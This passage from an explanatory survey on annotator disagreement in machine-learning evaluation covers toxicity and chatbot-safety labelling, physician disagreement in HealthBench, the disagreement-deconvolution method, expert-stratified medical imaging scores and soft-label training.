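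Annotators' reasons can also show disagreement that their labels don't. Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, collected reasons for the same kind of task and found that in about 13% of cases people gave the same label but understood the text differently. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) reports that annotators who could choose several labels chose only one 83% of the time, and concludes that much of the variation comes from differences between people rather than from each person's uncertainty. That inference calls for some caution, because people changed their answers 27% of the time on the entailment task in the retest by Abercrombie and colleagues, so someone who chooses a single label may choose a different one two weeks later.

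In *ToxiREX*, a study of toxicity (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), native speakers of six languages read Reddit comments in their threads and answered several questions about what each comment implied. They then reviewed their own disagreements. The share of identical answers ranged from 34% to 82%. After the researchers allowed for errors and for answers that differed but were compatible, agreement was at least 72%, and most of the remaining differences were subjective. Much of the initial disagreement came from errors or from different descriptions of the same reading. Detailed questions probably produce more of these differing descriptions, because they give people more ways to describe a comment they understand alike.

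### Many annotators of known background

A panel of four is too small to show whether people of similar backgrounds share a view. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) used much larger panels in *DICES Dataset* to study the safety of chatbot conversations. Annotators judged the chatbot's last reply in conversations where other people had tried to provoke it into unsafe answers.

In the larger of the dataset's two parts, 173 annotators in the United States and India rated 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 annotators on each. In the smaller part, 123 annotators in the United States all rated the same 350 conversations. Aroyo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers in twelve groups, defined by three age bands and four racial or ethnic categories. Because all 123 annotators rated every conversation, differences between groups can't come from one group having seen worse conversations. Researchers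 can also draw smaller panels from ones this large, for instance to study how many annotators to recruit.

Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 annotators for low-quality work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. These criteria don't depend on agreement with the majority, but they affected groups unequally. The published counts imply that the filter removed six of the 29 Black annotators and none of the 22 Latine annotators.

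Among the 104 annotators who remained, groups differed in how much their members agreed, but the ranking depended on the measure. Latine annotators had the highest inter-rater reliability. When Aroyo and colleagues instead measured the share of people who chose the most popular answer, White annotators agreed most and multiracial annotators least. That share isn't corrected for chance, so a high value doesn't necessarily indicate a shared view of the difficult conversations. These figures don't compare agreement within groups with agreement between them.

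Safety experts at Google also labelled the 350 conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority vote on 34% of them. The experts called 30% of the conversations unsafe when the crowd called them safe, and the reverse happened on only 4%. Random mistakes would be unlikely to produce such a lopsided result. The experts, who also write the annotation guidelines, may have noticed risks that the crowd missed, or they may have applied a stricter standard. We can't tell which from the labels without knowing both groups' reasons.

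The same problem affects the whole dataset. Collecting labels from a hundred annotators can show precisely how they split on an item, but not why. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they still need a way to separate sincere differences of belief from annotator error, poor task design and low-quality items.

### Physicians judging chatbot answers

Physicians disagree about chatbots' medical replies, as people do about toxicity. HealthBench is OpenAI's test of how well chatbots handle health questions. To check its scoring, physicians read a conversation, a chatbot's reply and a written criterion, and decided whether the reply met the criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each combining one conversation, one reply and one of 34 criteria. The physicians disagreed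 on 22.5% of the cases.

Borgohain and Mariathas scored each judgment as 1 for "met" and 0 for "not met", then divided the variance of these scores into three parts. Differences in how lenient physicians were overall accounted for 2.4%, and differences in how often replies met each criterion accounted for 15.8%. Neither factor explained the remaining 81.8% (the residual), which they interpret as physicians reacting differently to particular cases, plus random variation in each physician's judgment between occasions. They conclude that the limit on agreement is largely structural.

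The residual also includes differences in quality between individual cases, because the model has no term for them. If two physicians both pass a good reply and both fail a dangerous one on the same criterion, they agree completely, but the difference between the two replies still goes into the residual.

We can estimate the size of this part from the disagreement rate. If a share *p* of physicians would pass a reply, two of them will disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and the variance of their judgments is half of this, *p*(1 − *p*). The average disagreement rate between pairs is .22, so the average variance within a case is about .11. The total variance is .181, so disagreement accounts for about 61% of it. The other 39% reflects real differences between cases. In the model, the criteria explain 15.8 points of that, which leaves about 23 points in the residual. More than a quarter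 of the 81.8% residual is therefore not disagreement. Disagreement is still the largest part of the variance, but the residual overstates it.

The 2.4% for physician identity measures only how lenient or strict each physician is overall. Two physicians could have the same overall pass rate even if one was strict about emergency referrals and the other about tone. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed for the possibility that each physician treats each criterion differently, the share of variance attributed to the criteria fell by half. Apparently, some of that variance came from physicians applying the criteria in different ways.

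No physician judged the same case twice, so we don't know how much of the disagreement comes from stable differences of opinion and how much from physicians being inconsistent in their own judgments. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who saw the same slide again repeated a diagnosis of atypia, a borderline abnormality, only 53% of the time. They suggest that similar inconsistency could make up 20% to 40% of HealthBench's residual, though they have no data to test this. Also, 94.1% of the cases had only two graders, so when graders disagreed, we usually can't tell which of them most physicians would side with.

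The study's most useful result is about missing information. Physicians had separately tagged some of the conversations by whether they contained uncertainty and whether more information could resolve it. Borgohain and Mariathas compared the resulting 8,526 cases.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Cases on which physicians split | Odds of a split, relative to no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
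| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Physicians were no more likely to disagree when medicine had no clear answer, perhaps because they could agree that a good reply should admit the uncertainty. They disagreed much more often when the conversation left out information they needed. This suggests that test designers could prevent some disagreement by supplying more context.

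The comparison isn't an experiment, though, and conversations with missing context may also be judged on criteria that are harder to apply. Physicians split on 30.0% of cases about whether a chatbot sought more context, but on 19.2% of cases about whether it hedged appropriately. A better test would give a random half of the physicians the missing details and keep everything else the same. The tags also explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians split, so most splits have some other cause.

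Borgohain and Mariathas looked for other causes but found little. Physicians split slightly more often on criteria that called for a value judgment than on factual ones, but this difference explained only about 1% of the variation. Whether physicians were judging cases in their own specialty made no detectable difference, although the researchers had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases they judged. A model using simple features such as the length of the reply predicted splits with a ROC AUC of .58, and one using numerical representations of the full text did no better than guessing.

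HealthBench's automated judge, the language model GPT-4.1, had a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met") of .709 against the physicians' labels. Physicians scored between .57 and .73 against each other, depending on the subject. In HealthBench's own evaluation, agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between the judge and physicians and among physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas argue that the judge's score mainly reflects the limit set by physician disagreement.

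Disagreement among physicians limits how often a judge can agree with them, but as with the majority oracle, that limit is probably higher than the rate at which physicians agree with each other. On an average case, two physicians agree 78% of the time and disagree 22% of the time. The less common label therefore has an average share of between 11% and 22%, so the best possible judge would agree with a randomly chosen physician between 78% and 89% of the time. A judge that agrees with physicians only as often as they agree with each other could still improve by up to 11 points.

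## Re-scoring existing test sets against individual annotators

Some datasets keep each annotator's individual answers, called disaggregated labels. These let anyone score a system against individual people without collecting new data. The simplest way is to count each answer as its own test case, as in the three-comment example.

This raw count includes slips. If an annotator meant to click "toxic" and missed, a filter that removes the comment loses a point. Gordon and colleagues developed the *disagreement deconvolution* to remove slips while keeping real differences of opinion. The method estimates how often annotators record something other than their primary label, uses that estimate to correct each item's label shares, and scores systems against the corrected shares.

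### How slips distort label shares

The method's noise model assumes that an annotator usually records their primary label. With probability *f*, the flip rate, they instead record one of the other labels, each equally likely. The flip rate can vary from item to item.

Suppose "toxic" is the primary label of 70% of annotators and the flip rate is 10%. The recorded share of "toxic" will be .7 × .9 + .3 × .1, or 66%. Slips pull the shares towards an even split because the larger group has more answers to lose. With two labels, this formula reverses the effect:

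primary share = (recorded share − *f*) / (1 − 2*f*)

Here it gives (.66 − .1) / .8, which is 70% again. With *K* labels, the formula subtracts *f* / (*K* − 1) from the recorded share and divides by 1 − *Kf* / (*K* − 1).

When a recorded share is smaller than slips alone would produce, the formula gives a negative number. The method sets that share to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. For example, if 10% of annotators call a comment toxic and the flip rate is 12%, the corrected shares are 0% toxic and 100% non-toxic. A high enough flip rate therefore reproduces the majority vote, while a rate of zero leaves the raw answers unchanged.

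### Estimating the flip rate

With two labels, people change their answer on a retest when exactly one of their two answers is a flip. If *r* is the share who change their answer, then *r* = 2*f*(1 − *f*), and solving for the flip rate gives

*f* = (1 − √(1 − 2*r*)) / 2

Ideally, every annotator would label every item several times, but Jigsaw has repeated annotations for only a small part of its comments, and few comments have more than two. Gordon and colleagues therefore sorted the comments into 20 bands by their share of toxic labels, each band .05 wide, and assumed that comments in the same band have the same flip rate. Wider bands give a steadier estimate but fit each comment less well. For other datasets, they recommend at least ten bands, each containing at least 100 items with two or more retests.

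Pooling also hides differences between annotators, which lowers the estimated flip rate. If half the annotators change their answer 10% of the time and the other half 48%, the average is 29%, which the formula converts to a flip rate of .18. The true average flip rate is .23, because the formula rises faster at higher values of *r*. Retesting at short intervals also lowers the estimate. Both underestimates leave too many slips in the data, which makes systems look worse than they are.

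For datasets without retests, the method uses singular value decomposition, a matrix factorisation technique used in recommender systems. It arranges the answers in a grid, with a row for each item and a column for each annotator, and finds a few patterns that explain the filled cells, such as a group of annotators who tolerate swearing. It then predicts each annotator's answer from those of similar annotators. A perfect predictor of primary labels would be wrong only when an annotator had flipped, so its error rate would equal the flip rate.

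A real predictor makes other errors as well. On Jigsaw's data, its error rate was .222 on answers it had not seen, while retests gave a flip rate of .122. Gordon and colleagues instead used its error rate on the training answers, which was .163. They used unseen answers only to choose the model's settings, so that it wouldn't memorise the grid. Training error is normally too low because the model has already fitted those answers, but here that partly offsets the predictor's weaknesses. Without retests, though, nobody can check whether the two effects cancel. The technique also treats a settled opinion as a slip if no group of annotators shares it, which removes real disagreement and raises the score.

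### The six-to-four comment

Comments with a toxic share between .55 and .6 had a retest rate of *r* = .291. The formula gives a flip rate of about .18, which the paper prints as .176. For a comment that six of ten annotators called toxic, the corrected shares are

- toxic: (.6 − .176) / (1 − .352) = 65%
- not toxic: (.4 − .176) / (1 − .352) = 35%

The paper's worked example gives 54% toxic and 28% not toxic, with the remaining 18% as non-primary labels. It attributes the first two figures to the formula above, but the formula doesn't produce them. They match the formula's results multiplied by .824, the probability that an answer isn't a flip, so they appear to describe recorded answers. The 60% of answers recorded as "toxic" consists of 54% from people whose primary label is "toxic" and 6% from people whose primary label is "not toxic" but who flipped.

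The method then builds a new test set by drawing at least ten labels for each item at random from the corrected shares. Any standard metric can compare a system's single decision with those labels. In the worked example, the draw includes the 18% as a third outcome and then discards it. The ratio of 54 to 28 is still about 65 to 35, so the discrepancy doesn't change the balance for this comment. But the comment gets about eight labels on average instead of ten, so contested comments count slightly less than clear ones in the final score.

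### Results for five datasets

Gordon and colleagues re-scored the majority oracle on three social tasks and two classic machine-learning tasks. Its score against aggregated labels is perfect on all five.

| Dataset | Metric | Raw answers | Corrected, using retests | Corrected, using matrix factorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw toxicity | ROC AUC | .697 | .734 | .806 |
| | Precision | .710 | .774 | .806 |
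| | Recall | .413 | .494 | .623 |
| | *Average flip rate* | – | .122 | .163 |
| Article credibility | Accuracy | 49.1% | – | 62.6% |
| | *Average flip rate* | – | – | .302 |
| Adult content | Accuracy | 79.1% | 79.5% | 83.5% |
| | *Average flip rate* | – | .054 | .226 |
| Word sense | Accuracy | 98.7% | – | 99.7% |
| | *Average flip rate* | – | – | .100 |
| CIFAR-10H | Accuracy | 90.1% | – | 91.1% |
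| | *Average flip rate* | – | – | .114 |

The credibility data consist of 50 articles that 26 freelancers rated as credible, not credible or in between. The adult-content data contain web pages sorted into five classes and include 5,840 retests. In the word-sense task, annotators choose which meaning a word has in a sentence, such as whether "java" is the drink or the programming language. CIFAR-10H holds the individual labels for 10,000 of the CIFAR-10 photographs.

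The gap between social and classic tasks is visible in the raw answers, so it doesn't depend on the correction. The two groups aren't sharply separated, though, since adult content is only 11 points below CIFAR-10H but 30 points above credibility.

The corrections are less certain. The largest, 13.5 points for credibility, relies entirely on matrix factorisation applied to 50 articles. For adult content, where both estimates exist, factorisation gave a flip rate four times as high as retests. The word-sense figure also looks odd, because if annotators flipped 10% of the time, far more than 1.3% of their answers should have differed from the majority. This may be because the average gives every band equal weight, including contested bands that contain few items.

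For Jigsaw, which has plentiful retests, Gordon and colleagues also checked how much sampling error in the retest data affects the scores. Using low and high plausible values of *r* in every band kept the oracle's precision between .773 and .781 and its recall between .477 and .496. Switching to matrix factorisation raised recall to .623, so the choice of estimator matters much more than sampling error. They warn that badly chosen settings can inflate scores considerably, and recommend fixing the settings in advance for competitions.

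### What ".95 to .73" compares

The paper's best-known result, a fall in ROC AUC from .95 to .73, compares two different systems. The best published model scored .95 against aggregated labels, while the oracle scored .73 against corrected individual labels. The oracle's own score fell from 1 to .734.

Gordon and colleagues also re-scored one trained model, the popular competition architecture mentioned earlier, which allows a like-for-like comparison.

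| | ROC AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model, aggregated labels | .973 | .527 | .827 |
| Trained model, corrected individual labels | .726 | .514 | .499 |
| Majority oracle, corrected individual labels | .734 | .774 | .494 |

The like-for-like fall, from .973 to .726, is slightly larger than the headline one, and nearly all of it comes from lower recall. If two in ten annotators call each of a hundred comments toxic, those comments produce 200 "toxic" answers per thousand, and a filter that follows the majority misses all of them. Under aggregated labels, the same comments count as non-toxic, so the filter misses nothing. Precision hardly changes, probably because the credit the filter loses when annotators dissent on comments it was right to remove is offset by the credit it gains for comments it removed wrongly but that a minority found toxic.

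### Is the oracle's score an upper bound?

The trained model's recall of .499 is higher than the oracle's .494, although Gordon and colleagues describe the oracle's scores as the highest that any classifier could achieve. The difference is tiny, but it supports the theory section's point that the oracle is unbeatable only on accuracy. The published precision and recall imply that the trained model removed about one and a half times as much as the oracle to gain that half a percentage point.

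The oracle gives only yes-or-no answers, so its ROC AUC of .734 isn't a strict limit either. The trained model, at .726, could still have considerable room to improve.

This affects Gordon and colleagues' recommendation to compare systems across tasks by dividing a system's corrected score by the oracle's. The trained model would then get 99% for ROC AUC, 66% for precision and 101% for recall. Accuracy is safer for this kind of comparison.

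The oracle is useful even before a model exists. Training a good toxicity classifier may take far more than 1,000 comments, but Gordon and colleagues point out that a pilot of that size is enough to estimate the oracle's score. If even the oracle would leave too many people unhappy, the team can change the task or the product before paying for the full dataset.

### Checking the correction

Testing the method requires knowing annotators' primary labels. In a small part of Jigsaw's data, some annotators had labelled the same comment three or more times, and Gordon and colleagues took each person's most frequent answer as their primary label. They used the resulting 2,662 primary labels on 577 comments as an ideal test set. To imitate an ordinary test set, they picked one of each person's answers at random. They applied the deconvolution to the ordinary set, without using the ideal set to estimate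 the flip rate.

The correction closed 27.4% of the gap between the oracle's accuracy and its accuracy on the ideal set, and 35.5% of the gap in ROC AUC, so most of the error in both scores remained. It also reduced the K-L divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the label shares and the ideal shares from .66 to .38.

The estimates of the flip rate were more accurate than that might suggest. Retests in bands gave .112 and matrix factorisation gave .136, against .101 in the ideal set. The ideal set's figure is probably a little low, because someone who flips twice in three answers appears to have the wrong primary label. If everyone had answered exactly three times, a true flip rate of .114 would show up as .101. Most of the remaining error in the scores must therefore come from other sources, such as the small number of answers per comment or the assumption that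 everyone flips equally often.

### What the method assumes

The noise model assumes that flips are spread evenly over all the other labels. This makes no difference with two labels, but with more it is unrealistic, because people who mislabel a photograph of a cat are much more likely to choose "dog" than "lorry". Suppose 60% of annotators label a photograph "cat" and 40% label it "dog", and every "dog" is a slip. With ten labels and CIFAR-10H's average flip rate of .114, the correction subtracts only about 1.3 points from each label, and after rescaling the share for "cat" is still 60%. This may be why the correction added just one point to CIFAR-10H's accuracy. Gordon and colleagues say that developers could drop the assumption by collecting *K* times as many retests from each annotator.

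They also acknowledge that the correction might not reduce noise if people differ in how often they flip. They reply that it removes too much disagreement only when an unusual number of slips fall on one item, which becomes exponentially less likely as annotators are added. That is less reassuring for comments with only four annotators, although the drop in K-L divergence suggests that the correction helps on average.

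A more basic problem is that some annotators might accept either answer. The method gives a filter no credit for matching an annotator's second choice, even if the annotator would hardly mind. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge this, giving the example of a fact-checker who judges an article differently on two occasions because different parts caught their attention. They suggest that future versions weight each error by how much it matters to the annotator.

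The size of this problem depends on how people waver, which two answers per person can't show. On the six-to-four comment, the deconvolution estimates that 35% of annotators would object if the filter removed it. But suppose that 31% of annotators always call the comment toxic, 11% never do, and the other 58% are undecided and answer at random. This would also give a toxic share of 60% and a retest rate of 29%, yet only 11% would firmly object. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that subtracting the retest rate from the disagreement between people isolates the persistent part. The result is 48% − 29%, or 19 points, under both explanations, so the persistent disagreement could come from a few people with firm views or many with weak ones.

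The corrected score predicts what stakeholders will think only if the annotators resemble them. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge this limit but say every evaluation shares it. Their method also gives each annotator one vote, so the easiest way for a developer to raise the score is to please the largest group. They argue that majority voting already has this effect but hides it, whereas a corrected score shows how many people the system leaves dissatisfied. They propose letting stakeholders decide how much weight each viewpoint gets, and they later developed this idea into jury learning, which lets a developer choose whose judgements count.

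### Comparing a model with another expert

Medical imaging has the same problem, since specialists often disagree about a scan. Stutz and colleagues (2023) found that reducing dermatologists' differing diagnoses to a single label makes models look better than they are, much as it does with toxicity. But a different way of using the individual labels can make a model look even better.

*Discrepancy Ratio* (Lovchinsky, Daks et al., 2020) proposed judging a model relative to how much the experts disagree with each other. As *Learn2Agree* (Wang, Gao et al., 2021) describes it, the ratio compares how much the model differs from the annotators with how much the annotators differ from each other. A ratio below 1 means the model is closer to the annotators than they are to one another.

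The three comments from the theory section, which 10%, 40% and 80% of annotators labeled toxic, show how this changes the verdict. Averaged across the three comments, two randomly chosen annotators disagree 32.7% of the time.

| Filter | Accuracy against aggregated labels | Agreement with annotators | Disagreement with annotators | Discrepancy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority oracle | 100% | 76.7% | 23.3% | .71 |
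| Wrongly removes comment B (40% toxic) | 66.7% | 70% | 30% | .92 |
| Wrongly removes comment A (10% toxic) | 66.7% | 50% | 50% | 1.53 |

Scoring against individual annotators lowers the oracle from 100% to 76.7%, because every disagreement counts as a shortfall from perfect agreement. The discrepancy ratio divides the same 23.3% by the disagreement between two people. By this measure, the oracle does better than a typical annotator, and so does even the filter that gets comment B wrong. Contested items lower a model's agreement with individuals, but they also make the human benchmark easier to beat.

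Lovchinsky and colleagues found that their models far exceeded the average expert on two medical imaging tasks and beat even the best experts. This fits the simulations by Richie and colleagues, but it shows only that the models agreed with the experts unusually well. The ratio would penalise an expert who noticed a disease that the others had missed.

A model can also score poorly in absolute terms and still do better than most people. In *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, Kucharski re-examined a dataset of emotions in text by comparing each annotator with the consensus. A language model trained on the consensus had an F1 of only .46 against it, but did better than 87% of the annotators.

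The choice of agreement measure also matters. Wang and colleagues inverted the ratio, so that values above 1 favour the model, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa. Models trained on majority votes scored 1.04 on physiotherapists' judgements of patients with chronic pain, and .76 on bone X-rays. The formula first passes each kappa through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes it into a narrow range, so a score of .76 does not mean that the model is three-quarters as good as an annotator. A model with a kappa of 0, no better than chance, would score .68 even if the annotators agreed perfectly, and .76 if their kappa were .65.

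The two approaches are useful for different decisions. A hospital choosing between a model and a third radiologist needs to know how the model compares with a person, and a platform deciding whether to remove comments automatically needs to know how many people will object.

### Separating clear cases from disputed ones

In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that averaging over all items can hide how much worse a model is than an expert. They assume that if a share *p* of experts chose the majority label, another expert will choose it with probability *p*, which is also that expert's expected accuracy. At *p* = .5, an expert does no better than someone guessing between two labels.

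F1 also depends on how common positive cases are. If *m* is the share of items whose majority label is positive, then

expected F1 = 2*mp* / (2*mp* + 1 − *p*)

With *p* = .9, an expert's expected F1 is .90 when half the cases are positive but only .15 when 1% are. A low F1 can therefore be due more to the disease being rare than to the expert being inaccurate.

They tested this on CheXpert, a Stanford collection of chest X-rays. Five radiologists had labelled each of 500 test images, and three others had read the same images independently. The coin toss predicted the accuracy of these three quite well. They averaged .63 where the five had split three to two, against a predicted .60, and .95 where the five were unanimous. Elangovan and colleagues then compared the three radiologists with several general-purpose AI models at each level of agreement. The results for Google's Gemini 3 on two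 of the nine findings show both the value of this approach and a weakness.

| Finding | Radiologists behind the majority label | X-rays | F1: radiologists | F1: Gemini 3 | Accuracy: radiologists | Accuracy: Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 3 of 5 | 142 | .64 | .67 | .66 | .63 |
| | 4 of 5 | 196 | .71 | .69 | .79 | .72 |
| | 5 of 5 | 162 | .70 | .35 | .98 | .91 |
| | All | 500 | .68 | .66 | .81 | .75 |
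| Support devices | 3 of 5 | 50 | .72 | .75 | .67 | .62 |
| | 4 of 5 | 105 | .93 | .86 | .90 | .77 |
| | 5 of 5 | 345 | .98 | .76 | .98 | .72 |
| | All | 500 | .93 | .78 | .93 | .72 |

For an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly), Gemini 3's F1 score is only .02 below the radiologists' overall, but .35 below on the unanimous X-rays. Elangovan and colleagues present the larger gap as a weakness that wasn't visible in the overall score. But only six of those 162 X-rays (3.7%) were positive. Judging by the published figures, Gemini 3 found four of the six and raised about 13 false alarms. Its accuracy was 7 points below the radiologists' on these 162 X-rays and 6 points below overall, so the gap in accuracy was already visible in the overall results.

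The evidence from support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, is much stronger. On the 345 unanimous X-rays, nearly half of them positive, Gemini 3 trailed the radiologists by 22 points of F1 and 26 points of accuracy. On the 50 most disputed images, its F1 was slightly higher than theirs. A test set made up mainly of disputed images could therefore have made a clearly inferior system look equal to an expert. Here the overall scores already showed a large gap, though it was smaller than the gap on the unanimous X-rays.

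Elangovan and colleagues found a similar pattern in about 200,000 mammograms. The model's accuracy was 25 points below the human figure where two doctors had disagreed and a third had decided, and 42 points below it where the two had agreed. But no independent doctor had read these images, so the researchers simulated one by drawing at random from the labels that defined the correct answer. The simulated doctor therefore always scored 100% on unanimous cases, and any model that made mistakes on them would score lower.

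Elangovan and colleagues argue that on images where 60% of experts back the majority label, any classifier can expect an accuracy of about 60% against that label. This describes another expert better than it describes a model, because a model's labels don't have to vary as experts' do. An oracle that always gave the majority label would score 100%. The models in their study did score close to 60% on such images, but other models could still score higher.

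They recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement whenever experts themselves score poorly, along with the number of items and the share of positive cases at each level. This would have shown that the cardiomegaly result came from six X-rays. It would also show when a model with a good discrepancy ratio on disputed cases fails on ones that every expert gets right, which the ratio misses.

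Developers shouldn't go further and drop the disputed items, however. Gordon and colleagues object to that practice because it raises test scores while users still encounter such items. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) gives a reason for particular concern in surgery, based on systems that check images during gallbladder removal to confirm that the surgeon has exposed the right anatomy before cutting. With the overall rate of false confirmations fixed at 10%, its statistical model predicts that better systems will have a lower rate on clear cases but a higher one on disputed cases, rising from 13% towards 30%. Eleven real systems followed this pattern, with a rank correlation of .89 between ROC AUC and false confirmations on disputed cases, but they shared development data and the 95% confidence interval ran from −.03 to .92.

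## Modelling experiments: predicting the spread of judgements

Re-scoring changes how we measure a system but not what it does. Developers can also train a model to predict the label shares, so that for the six-to-four comment it outputs "60% of annotators would call this toxic" instead of "toxic". An item's full set of shares is its *soft label*, while a majority vote gives a *hard label*, which puts all the weight on one answer.

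### How soft-label training works

Soft-label training differs from ordinary training only in its target. For the six-to-four comment, it works like this:

1. Turn the votes into a target: .6 for "toxic" and .4 for "not toxic". A majority vote would give 1 and 0.
2. Run the model on the comment. Suppose it gives "toxic" a probability of .7 and "not toxic" .3.
3. Measure the error with *cross-entropy*: multiply each target share by the natural logarithm of the predicted probability, add the results and change the sign. Here that is −(.6 × ln .7 + .4 × ln .3), or .70. With the majority label it is −ln .7, or .36.
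4. Adjust the model to reduce the error. The model calculates a raw score for each label and converts these scores into probabilities. The gradient for each raw score is the predicted probability minus the target, and training moves the score in the opposite direction.

At a prediction of .7, the two targets push the model in opposite directions.

| Predicted probability of "toxic" | Gradient with the majority label | Gradient with the soft label |
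|---|---|---|
| .5 | −.5 (raise the score) | −.1 (raise the score) |
| .6 | −.4 (raise) | 0 (leave it) |
| .7 | −.3 (raise) | +.1 (lower) |
| .9 | −.1 (raise) | +.3 (lower) |

Training on the soft label moves the model's predicted probability towards .6, while training on the majority label moves it towards 1, or certainty, even though four out of ten annotators found the comment harmless. A model trained on majority labels can still produce middling probabilities, because similar comments may have opposite labels, but those probabilities need not match the votes on any one comment.

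Showing the model one randomly chosen vote at a time has the same effect, on average, as training on soft labels. At a prediction of .7, six votes in ten give a gradient of −.3 and four give +.7, which averages to +.1. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) compared the two methods on CIFAR-10H, the photographs with around 50 annotators each, using 8,000 images for training and the other 2,000 for testing. Average cross-entropy against the annotators' shares was .73 after training on majority votes, .51 after training on soft labels and .51 after training on sampled votes. Accuracy against the majority label barely changed (85.7%, 86.9% and 87.0%).

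They also tried label smoothing, which moves a little of the target onto the other labels without using the votes. This gave a cross-entropy of .63, so nearly half of the improvement may have come from using less extreme targets. With only five votes per image, sampled votes did slightly better than soft labels (.56 against .59).

### How much soft labels help

In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on three tasks, choosing data with substantial disagreement. They kept a pretrained model fixed and trained only a small classifier on top of it, ten times for each kind of label. They measured how far the predictions were from the annotators' shares using the K-L divergence, which is the cross-entropy minus the lowest value it could take on that item.

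| Task | Items | Annotators per item | Accuracy: majority labels | Accuracy: soft labels | K-L divergence: majority labels | K-L divergence: soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment (ChaosNLI) | 3,113 | 100 | 51.8% | 55.3% | .367 | .319 |
| Politeness (POPQUORN) | 3,700 | 6.7 | 52.0% | 52.0% | .430 | .361 |
| Photographs (from CIFAR-10H) | 1,103 | 50 | 78.5% | 78.1% | .596 | .406 |

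The divergence fell by 13%, 16% and 32%, or about 20% on average. The paper's abstract gives 32% as the average, but that is the figure for photographs alone. Only the entailment task showed a significant change in accuracy. Singh and colleagues also checked whether the models were most uncertain about the items that split annotators most. On entailment, soft labels more than doubled the correlation between model uncertainty and annotator disagreement, but only from .13 to .28.

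Soft-label training minimises divergence, so a lower divergence is partly to be expected. *Evaluation protocols for historical script classification* (2026) raises this problem about its own results on manuscripts. On pages in a transitional script, soft labels brought the predictions closer to an expert's judgement but reduced accuracy from 44% to 25%. The drop wasn't statistically significant, and accuracy meant little on these pages because the expert hadn't preferred any one script and the "correct" label was a convention.

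Collecting more votes also corrects old labels, so if a soft-trained model beats one trained on the original labels, the improvement may come from the corrections. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated the effect of corrections from that of soft labels using images of digits. They asked 480 people to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each possible digit, and collected about six sets of answers per image. The new majority label differed from the original on about 3% of the handwritten digits and about 33% of the synthetic digits, whose original labels came from a model.

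They then trained three small networks on the original labels, the new majority labels and the soft labels. The table gives the range of gains across the networks, in percentage points of accuracy against the new majority labels.

| Test images | Gain from relabelling | Further gain from soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten, annotators unanimous | −0.9 to +0.6 | +1.2 to +1.9 |
| Handwritten, annotators split | −0.4 to +1.7 | +0.9 to +4.9 |
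| Synthetic, annotators unanimous | +9.0 to +14.8 | +4.0 to +7.1 |
| Synthetic, annotators split | +0.7 to +4.4 | +4.4 to +6.3 |

Relabelling explains most of the improvement on the synthetic digits that everyone agreed about, but soft labels improved the results further in every row. A unanimous image's soft label is identical to its majority label, so the gains from soft labels on these images must come from what the networks learned from the disputed ones. Many of the gains on handwritten digits were small compared with the variation between runs. Soft labels had a much larger effect on the predicted shares. On disputed images, replacing the new majority labels with soft labels cut the best network's K-L divergence by 60% for handwritten digits and 47% for synthetic ones.

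People disagree about a smudged digit because they can't read it, but they disagree about an insult for other reasons. The closest evidence for toxicity comes from *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2025), which tested 14 training methods on six datasets, including ones on hate speech, offensive language and misogyny. Soft labels and training on every individual answer both beat majority voting on most of the datasets. They also did at least as well as most of the more elaborate methods, even those that directly optimised the score used in the test.

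Soft labels don't always help, though. In *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, Inoshita and Ueno (2026) used Reddit comments that three to five annotators had sorted into 28 emotions. Three standard kinds of classifier matched the proportion of annotators choosing each emotion slightly worse when trained on soft labels than when trained on majority labels. The soft-trained classifiers seem to have spread their probability too thinly, since making all their predictions more confident afterwards improved the match.

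### Scoring a predicted split

Suppose a model gives the six-to-four comment an 80% probability of being toxic. The *Manhattan distance* adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares: |.8 − .6| + |.2 − .4|, or .4. It ranges from 0 for a perfect prediction to 2 for the worst possible one. The cross-entropy of the same prediction is −(.6 × ln .8 + .4 × ln .2), or .78. The lowest possible cross-entropy on this comment is .67, which a model reaches by predicting 60%.

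That minimum makes cross-entropy hard to interpret. If all ten annotators called a second comment toxic and a model gives that label a probability of only .6, the cross-entropy is −ln .6, or .51, which looks better than the .67 for a perfect prediction on the split comment. The Manhattan distances, .8 and 0, rank the two predictions correctly. Cross-entropy also becomes infinite if a model gives zero probability to a label that even one annotator chose.

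*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition for predicting disagreement. Earlier editions used cross-entropy, but the organisers dropped that metric after Rizzi and colleagues (2024) showed that it had several counterintuitive properties and that Manhattan distance suited two-label tasks better.

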